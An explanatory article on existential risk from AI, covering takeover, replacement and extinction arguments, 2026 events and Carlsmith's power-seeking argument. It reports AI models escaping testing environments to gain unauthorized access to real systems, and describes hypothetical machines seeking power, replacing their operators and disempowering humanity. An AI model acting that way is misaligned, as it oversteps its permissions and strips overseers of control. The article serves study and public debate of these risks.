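# Existential Risk from Machines That Outthink Humans: Outperformance, Replacement and Takeover

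## What people fear: being outperformed, replaced or ruled by machines

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects. Versions of this worry predate the computer. Mathematicians and philosophers took it up after the Second World War, and by 2026 some of the people building the most capable AI systems were saying publicly that they shared it.

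People have used the same few phrases, currently most often "doom", for quite different events. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who estimate the chance of doom mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who argues for one of these can easily think they have argued for all of them.

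### Four claims that people run together

1. Machines will outperform people at intellectual work.
2. Machines will replace people, who will lose work, standing or influence.
3. Machines will take control of humanity's future.
4. Machines will cause human extinction.

People tend to slide down this list as if each line led to the next. None of them does so on its own.

In a capability challenge, a machine matches or beats people at a task, or a range of tasks, while people remain in charge. Chess is an example. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, but people still play, hold world championships and earn a living at it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences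 of Automation* (1960) that machines often beat people at tasks without being more intelligent than people in any way. But he warned that because people react slowly, a fast machine may do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing, much as a car may hit a wall before the driver can brake.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the replacement of horses as a warning for people, a comparison retold in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Carriages and ploughs at first made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later did the work without them. Farmers switched because tractors suited them better, and no machine had to take power for that to happen. People could be replaced the same way, through many purchases that each make sense to the buyer.

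In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines control humanity without wiping it out. They have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", which they carry out by interfering with every part of human life, and they lobotomize people who resist. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes the novelette in its timeline of early ideas.

Extinction could also come without any machine taking control, for example if someone used an obedient AI system to make a plague. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction. In the first, AI systems acquire goals that clash with human interests and escape human control. In the second, people use AI to cause the catastrophe themselves, by accident or on purpose. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that chemists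 had designed to find medicines, which researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones.

So strong evidence for one of these claims may be weak evidence for the others. An AI system's proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades is strong evidence that machines outperform people at mathematics, but it is weak evidence about who will be employed in twenty years, and weaker still about whether any machine will seek power.

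### Agents, misalignment, takeover

Most of the argument about control concerns agents, which are systems that pursue goals by planning and acting in the world. A program that only translates a paragraph is barely an agent, but one that arranges a trip on request by comparing flights, paying for one and finding another when the airline cancels clearly is. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual domains, so beating every human at both chess and mathematics would fall far short. A system can be an agent without being superintelligent, or the reverse. A mediocre system might spend all day pursuing a goal on the internet, while a brilliant one might only answer questions.

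Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or behaviour that its makers did not intend and would not want. A system can be misaligned without malice or consciousness. Swoboda and colleagues give the usual example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, so his food turned to gold too. Williamson's machines are misaligned in the same way, since they follow their instructions exactly.

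Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, in a way people cannot reverse. An agent that breaks into a company's servers acts against human wishes, but it has not taken over if people regain control of them. A government that lets software set its interest rates has not lost control permanently if it can stop using the software at any time.

Disempowerment is a broader term for humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether through takeover or more slowly. Writers use the word loosely. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, listed disempowerment in 2023 among the "immediate" risks of AI, alongside misinformation. As Swoboda and colleagues read him, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses it to mean AI systems stripping humanity of power, ending in extinction.

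Writers openly disagree about what "existential risk" means. Swoboda and colleagues propose that it should mean primarily the risk of human extinction, because that is what most people in the present debate are talking about. They acknowledge that the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly, to include a permanent collapse of civilization or a dystopia from which there is no recovery. Bostrom's definition is also broad, covering both humanity's early extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds a problem with defining the term by extinction alone, even for people concerned only with extinction. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe cannot be extinction as such, though it might be premature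 extinction.

Whether Williamson's story describes an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. If existential risk means only extinction, a world in which machines keep everyone alive under permanent guard does not count. Excluding such a world is awkward in a debate about machines taking control, and this is a good reason to prefer the broader definition, which covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

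### From Butler to the one-sentence statement

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist. The letter applied the new theory of evolution to machinery in a mostly serious tone. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the steamship and treated the pocket watch as a small animal descended from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century. He then asked what creature would succeed humanity as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors."

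Butler predicted that people would serve machines, not that they would go extinct. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off than in his wild state, since machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. This would happen without a revolt, as people devoted more and more of their lives to tending machines until they were completely dependent on them. He ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, the servitude had already begun. However much of it he meant, he described gradual disempowerment that involves no misaligned agent.

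Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, returned to the theme in 1951. In a BBC broadcast that May, he said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by cutting off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. He treated being outperformed and losing control as separate there, but linked them in another talk from about the same time. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He gave no reason why the machines would want to, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had developed the idea from his letter. Scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking.

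In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and therefore design still better machines. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, credits Good with being the first to formulate the fear that machines will take over the world. That fear is about a century older, but Good added the reason to expect the gap between machines and people to open quickly.

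His view of the outcome was not settled. In 1959 he had written that it could be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. The abstract of the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reprints, he was considering what would follow "if the machines took over and men became redundant and ultimately extinct". He had also lost faith in Turing's power switch. He suggested that a clever enough machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots.

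Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a general readership. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book gives its best-known comparison: the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans have cleverer brains, and humanity's fate would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. The comparison is about control, since gorillas still exist but their survival is no longer up to them. Unlike gorillas, humans have the advantage of making the first move.

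On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The statement showed that many well-informed people took extinction seriously, but it did not explain how AI might cause it. This omission probably helped it gather signatures, since a person afraid of engineered viruses and a person afraid of rogue machines could both sign it.

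### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage in building a language model. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote, adding that he thought it could happen by the end of the decade. He said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

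Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines implied. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

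Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the research meant to prevent misalignment) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was doing what it could, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Resignations over safety had become almost routine by then, but it was new for a serving head of alignment research to agree publicly with someone who had just resigned.

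Coxon's post also drew far more views than earlier posts like it, with more than 150 million by 10 September (Fortune, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts that had much the same message. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days. Politicians responded to Coxon's post almost at once. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

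Recent events help explain why this post drew more attention than the others. PBS noted in its report on the resignation that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Lichtenberg points to a more mundane cause, public opposition to data centers, which had become the majority view only that spring. He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that grows more plausible to people because they keep encountering it. A cascade can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence either way. His personal incentives are slightly better evidence, at least of his sincerity, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios'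 *Scoop* (2026).

The news coverage again blurred the difference between extinction and takeover. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported the support of Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher. But Christiano was quoted as warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which is takeover, or something close to it. Marks had written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The posts did not explain exactly what these people expected to happen, or by what steps.

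Judging these fears means answering several questions. How far ahead of people are machines, and will AI systems that help build better AI systems widen that lead much further? What would a system need besides ability to take over, why would it try, and at what points could people stop it? AI agents have already acted against their makers' wishes, but are those cases early signs of something worse or ordinary software failures described dramatically? Machines might also replace people as they replaced horses, without any takeover. Many informed critics think the whole subject is a mistake, either because the danger is too remote or improbable to deserve much effort, or because fear of it distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

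## Machines that outperform people, and how far that could go

### Chess and Go

Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and the best human players did not keep up. Magnus Carlsen holds the highest rating any person has reached, 2882 on the Elo scale, which predicts the score between two players from the gap between their ratings. The strongest programs are rated above 3500 on separate lists for computers. Human and computer ratings are not strictly comparable, but taken at face value, the gap means that Carlsen at his best could expect to score about three points in a hundred games.

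Computers took longer to master Go, which has far more possible positions than chess. Programs that searched through moves as Deep Blue did never reached professional strength. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo partly on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human players without learning from any human games. It started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

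None of this gave machines authority over either game. Human officials still write the rules, award the titles and check players for hidden phones. Professionals train with the programs and have improved by doing so. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed professional Go moves going back to 1950 and found that the quality of players' decisions rose noticeably after AlphaGo. The blogger djbinder (2026) explains in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Go professionals' careers survived because Go is a contest between people, so they can go on competing with each other however strong the machines become.

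But a chess program can only choose chess moves, which makes it a poor guide to systems that write software, send email and spend money.

How far a machine can outperform people also depends on the task. It can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can always force a draw. Chess and Go could be played far better than the best humans played them, but nobody could measure how much better until machines did it. Nobody knows how much better than people a machine could be at persuasion or military planning, which would matter much more in a struggle for control.

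### Mathematics and paid work in 2026

Mathematics is cumulative, as djbinder points out, and a theorem stays proved whoever or whatever proved it, so mathematicians cannot rely on their work being valued as a contest between people. In mid-2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist working at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

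Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on the error in that estimate. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note instead of a paper and released the proof itself as code for Lean. People or machines can write proofs in Lean in enough detail for a computer to check every step, so a computer can establish that a theorem is true before any person understands why. The code ran to 17.4 million lines. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines within a week.

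Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the collection in *On mass-produced math* and found that the model had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. At least three results were on a level with work that wins the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Forty-two percent came with complete Lean proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. They also estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

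In this batch, machines did more than find counterexamples, contrary to what some people expected. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. djbinder reached a similar conclusion from a wider count, in which counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI results than of human ones. In the same count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

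None of this has changed daily life much. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the OpenAI results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which engineers use throughout signal processing, but the gain is so slight that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He still thinks it would be foolish to dismiss the results, because people tend to find uses for new mathematical ideas once they understand them.

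In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that he and his colleagues used to say they would see warning signs before AI took over the world, such as machines solving major mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. He complains that many people who set such tests now invent a new one each time a machine passes the last. The complaint is fair, because someone who said in 2006 that a machine's solution to a famous problem would change their mind should explain why if it hasn't. But a mathematics test measures mathematical ability, and it may have been the wrong test for the risk of a takeover.

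OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model made no publishable progress on more than nine in ten of them. No mathematician could have done nearly as well, but the model was still far from solving every problem it was given.

Paid work is a broader test than mathematics. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents could complete real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. They gave agents the briefs and files from projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, then had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Many of the other agents' failures were crude, including files that would not open and videos that stopped far too early.

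When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had risen sharply in thirteen months, but the best agent still fell short on nearly three in five projects, at a time when AI systems were settling mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

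Machines probably do well at mathematics partly because proofs can be checked automatically. A system can try a thousand approaches to a proof and use Lean to reject the ones that don't work. No equivalent program can check whether a client will like a kitchen design. If ease of checking matters that much, machines will outperform people soonest where success is easy to verify and may lag for some time elsewhere. It is therefore more useful to ask what skills a system would need to take control, and how easily it could practice them, than to ask whether it has become "smarter than humans".

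### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the phrase "smarter than humans" altogether. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and published his arguments instead. People who fear AI, wrote Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and limited by what observation and experiment can teach it. He returned to the argument in November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

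Pinker had set out his reasoning more fully in 2022, in an exchange that Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball move is intelligent if the player wants to win and stupid if the player wants to lose, so the word means nothing without a goal and a setting. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets". He accepted that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarize in a single number called *g*. But he compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measurement of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves.

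Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass people. He agrees that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that this will happen just below human ability.

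Alexander answers the charge that he treats many abilities as one by arguing that the abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates, and something like it in birds, and comparisons between species support the everyday view that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. Across successive AI models, the ones that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

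Alexander also went through Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022, one of GPT-3's standard mistakes was failing to add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker clearly underestimated how far the method would go. But he had also written in 2022 that success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, because he did not think the term meant anything. His bad forecast is a reason to distrust his other forecasts, but it does not affect his argument about the term.

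If abilities have risen together through many generations of models, the next generation will probably be better at nearly everything, including things nobody has tested. This prediction hardly depends on whether a single faculty underlies the correlations, because companies gave later models more computing power and more training of every kind, which would raise most scores together either way.

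Correlations can't show that a system that is ahead on average is ahead at any particular task. *Contra Alexander on the bitter lesson and IQ* illustrates this with an imaginary "football quotient". The score would be a good guide to overall skill and might help to pick basketball players, but two people with the same score could have different strengths, and a fast player who scores often might be poor in defense. Robbins (2026) makes the same objection in a parody, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, with the question "Smarter at what?" The gap between the results on theorems and on freelance projects is a good reason to keep asking that question.

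Brock (2026) goes further than Pinker, arguing in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and notes that two AI researchers collected some seventy expert definitions of the word. This is a fair complaint about loose talk, but it gives little reassurance, because a machine that beat people at persuasion, planning, programming and biology would be just as dangerous if those were four unrelated talents.

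In the 2022 exchange, Aaronson used an example to avoid having to define superintelligence. He imagined a computer that thinks exactly what Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added sped-up copies of other great scientists and writers, thousands of each, all able to talk to one another. Aaronson thinks anyone would call that superintelligent, whether or not they could define the word. If a computer can in principle do what a brain does, such a system is possible, and whether people can build it is an engineering question.

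Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, citing his views on quantum physics and his proposal to prevent war through a world government, and that producing such advice in seconds would not make it better. Pinker also said that the number of possible theories grows so fast with their complexity that searching them a thousand times faster hardly helps. Aaronson answered that the imagined machine already has Einstein's gift for finding the right part of the search space, and the speed adds to that gift. Aaronson was right on this point, because his example included the talent before he added the speed.

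Pinker's better argument was that gathering evidence takes time, however fast scientists think. Particle accelerators and clinical trials can't be rushed, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had already granted that his artificial Einstein would face an excruciating wait for the results of experiments. This limit is real, but it slows drug testing a great deal and barely affects pure mathematics, where machines have now advanced furthest. Research on AI itself falls somewhere between them, because researchers can write and test code quickly but must wait for large training runs. How much the limit slows AI research matters a great deal for how far machines could go.

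### Machines that build better machines

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people, and the machines it designed could design better ones in turn. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

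Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong, because each machine could design a better one forever without any of them reaching twice human ability. This would happen if the first machine added half of human ability to what people can do, the next added a quarter, the one after that an eighth, and so on. Good showed that improvement could continue without people, but not that the steps would stay large or come quickly.

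A simple equation makes the difference visible:

dI/dt = I^k

Here *I* is the ability of the best AI system, and dI/dt is the rate at which that ability grows. The exponent *k* is how strongly present ability feeds further growth. A better system does more research, but each further improvement may be harder to find, and *k* combines these two opposing effects. If ability starts at 1, the solution is I = [1 + (1 − k)t]^(1/(1 − k)), or e^t when *k* is exactly 1. Three values of *k* give very different results.

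| *k* | Ability at time 0.5 | At time 1 | At time 2 | At time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | diverges | – |

When *k* is 0.5, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *k* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with compound interest. When *k* is 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and ability becomes infinite at time 2. Nothing physical can become infinite, so growth would accelerate until something outside the equation stopped it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

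Whoever writes down this kind of equation chooses *k*, so the mathematics is not evidence for an explosion, though people sometimes treat it that way. Only facts about AI research could settle the value of *k*, and early facts don't help much. At time 0.5 the three curves stand at 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8, so anyone with slightly noisy measurements could not tell slowing progress from runaway growth. The value of *k* could also change over time. It might be high while easy software improvements remain and drop once systems have made them.

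It is also unclear what *I* measures, which brings back Pinker's complaint. If a player's Elo rating rises by 400 points every year, the rating grows linearly, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, because each 400 points multiplies them by ten. Divergence in finite time is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale, because it appears on any scale that has no upper limit.

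### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have offered little.

Thorstad's main objection is diminishing returns. Researchers pick the easy ideas first, so later ideas take more effort. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also points to chess, Go and other fields in which exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear gains in performance. He therefore expects *k* in the equation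 to be low.

The chip example supports his argument less than it seems to. Over those four decades the density of chips rose about a millionfold, so an 18-fold increase in research effort produced a very large gain. If the number of researchers had grown in step with chip density, progress would have accelerated enormously. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect something similar of AI, because better systems would do the research and a company could run more copies of them. An explosion would depend on research effort growing faster than the problems get harder. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson judged from fairly thin data that improvements in software might well outpace diminishing returns.

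A chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much science, though, and a thousand copies of one AI system may all have the same idea. The calculation shows that self-improvement can continue even if research gets harder, but we still need to measure what AI systems contribute to AI research.

Thorstad's other main objection is that the slowest necessary part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the work of AI research instantly, and the remaining tenth still took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster, however capable the systems became. The bottleneck might be training runs, building chip factories or supplying electricity. Pinker saw the same limit in the laboratory and the clinic.

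Defenders reply that able researchers work around bottlenecks. They choose more informative experiments, try ideas on small models first and get more out of the chips they have. This is plausible to a degree, but nobody knows how far such workarounds can go. Defenders can also argue that even a tenfold acceleration would be alarming, since it would fit a decade of progress into a year.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2010 by suggesting that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, or roughly *k* = 1. Thorstad answers that this might hold for a few steps but not for the many that an explosion needs. He is right that Chalmers gives little reason to expect it to last. But even a few steps could matter if they began from systems that already matched the best human researchers.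 Thorstad's arguments are also much stronger against a sudden leap to vastly superhuman systems than against a slower climb to the same level, which would mainly give people more time to respond.

### What Google DeepMind found in its own work

By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies, so people could look for the feedback that Good predicted. In October Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to additional computing power and investment in the organization. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

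In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements may be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady, so AI could be a major factor without speeding progress up. Things may also have changed within a few weeks. Kavukcuoglu also had an obvious interest in making his company's methods sound powerful. Of the two, the October finding deserves more weight, because it rests on the company's measurements and was less exciting for an AI company to announce.

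It does not refute Good, however. While people have to help with most code changes, a critic who believes in bottlenecks would expect little acceleration, and so would someone who believes an explosion will start once people are no longer needed. The two would disagree about what happens to the rate of progress as the share of changes that need human help falls from 88% towards zero.

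## The steps between outperforming people and taking over

Even if AI systems came to carry out nearly all AI research and pulled far ahead of people, that alone would not put them in charge of anything. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to list what else would have to happen. Carlsmith, who was then working at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, also estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

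### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and each assumes the earlier ones are true. Thorstad (2026) criticizes the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* but gives the premises convenient names.

1. Possibility: by 2070 people will be able to build the relevant kind of AI system at a feasible cost.
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build it.
3. Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
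4. Power-seeking: some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and do great damage.
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The possibility premise already requires more than ability. The system must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It must also be an agent, and understand the world well enough to work out what it could do with more power over people. AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the Go board, so it cannot plan to stop anyone switching it off. The premise would be false if research stalled or such systems stayed too expensive. In 2021 it was a forecast about distant technology. By late 2026, with AI systems proving famous theorems and working as agents, it looked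 much more likely to be true.

The incentives premise could be false even if the technology worked, because narrow tools might give buyers all the ability they wanted. Translating a contract or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require long-range plans or an understanding of power. Carlsmith thinks that many other jobs would require them, and that planning might also emerge as a by-product of training. He counts the by-product case as an incentive too, just as people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if no other kind can be made.

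The alignment premise compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building a dangerous one that people would still want to use, so it can be true even if safe systems are possible. It would be false if safe systems were only slightly harder to build, or if dangerous ones were so obviously dangerous that nobody wanted them. Carlsmith worried that developers select systems for their measurable behavior without directly choosing or understanding the systems' objectives. But he also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

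The power-seeking premise is that people put the systems to use and the systems' attempts to gain power cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. Whether a capable machine would have any reason to seek power is a large question in itself. Even if it would, smaller accidents might already have frightened people into fixing the problem, or the systems might be too limited to do that much harm. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but the world has survived costlier disasters. One estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion.

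That is still far from disempowerment. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still be less capable than the best human organizations, which would have AI systems of their own. After a disaster, governments could order recalls or ban classes of system. Carlsmith notes that people have held back from cloning humans, and that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. The premise would be false if corrections like these kept pace with the danger. They might not if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from accidents, or if careful developers kept losing business to careless ones.

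The catastrophe premise is largely a value judgment. It would be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future, which some people expect because they think any sufficiently intelligent being will discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this, since making a system programmed to lose at chess more intelligent will make it better at losing and won't lead it to conclude that it should win.

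### From 5% to more than 10%

Carlsmith assigned each premise a probability, conditional on the premises before it. He considered the numbers tentative, and they are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the argument works.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
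| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because each probability is conditional, the multiplication doesn't require the premises to be independent. The rule for two claims is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the table applies it five times.

Doubling any one factor doubles the result. Someone who puts alignment difficulty at 80% and agrees with everything else gets 10.3%. Doubling disempowerment as well gives 20.6%. Disagreement about these two factors can raise the result most, because doubling any of the others would push it past 100%. Moving the catastrophe premise from 95% to certainty adds only about a quarter of a percentage point.

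In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who treated possibility and incentives as certain, and kept his other four numbers, would get 9.9%. That update is probably too simple, because his 40% for alignment difficulty allowed for the progress researchers might make in fifty years, and they would have less time if the dangerous systems arrived decades early.

His uncertainty was much wider than a single figure suggests. When he used low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In the online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter objected that 5% means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster, which seemed to them like a lot of confidence.

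### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives a much shorter argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" the paper means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of the premises, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

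The science might be too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to take over, a possibility Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau. They object that the danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be enough if people had put them in charge of weapons and much of the economy. So even if Steven Pinker is right to doubt superintelligence, that would not show that AI will plateau at a safe level.

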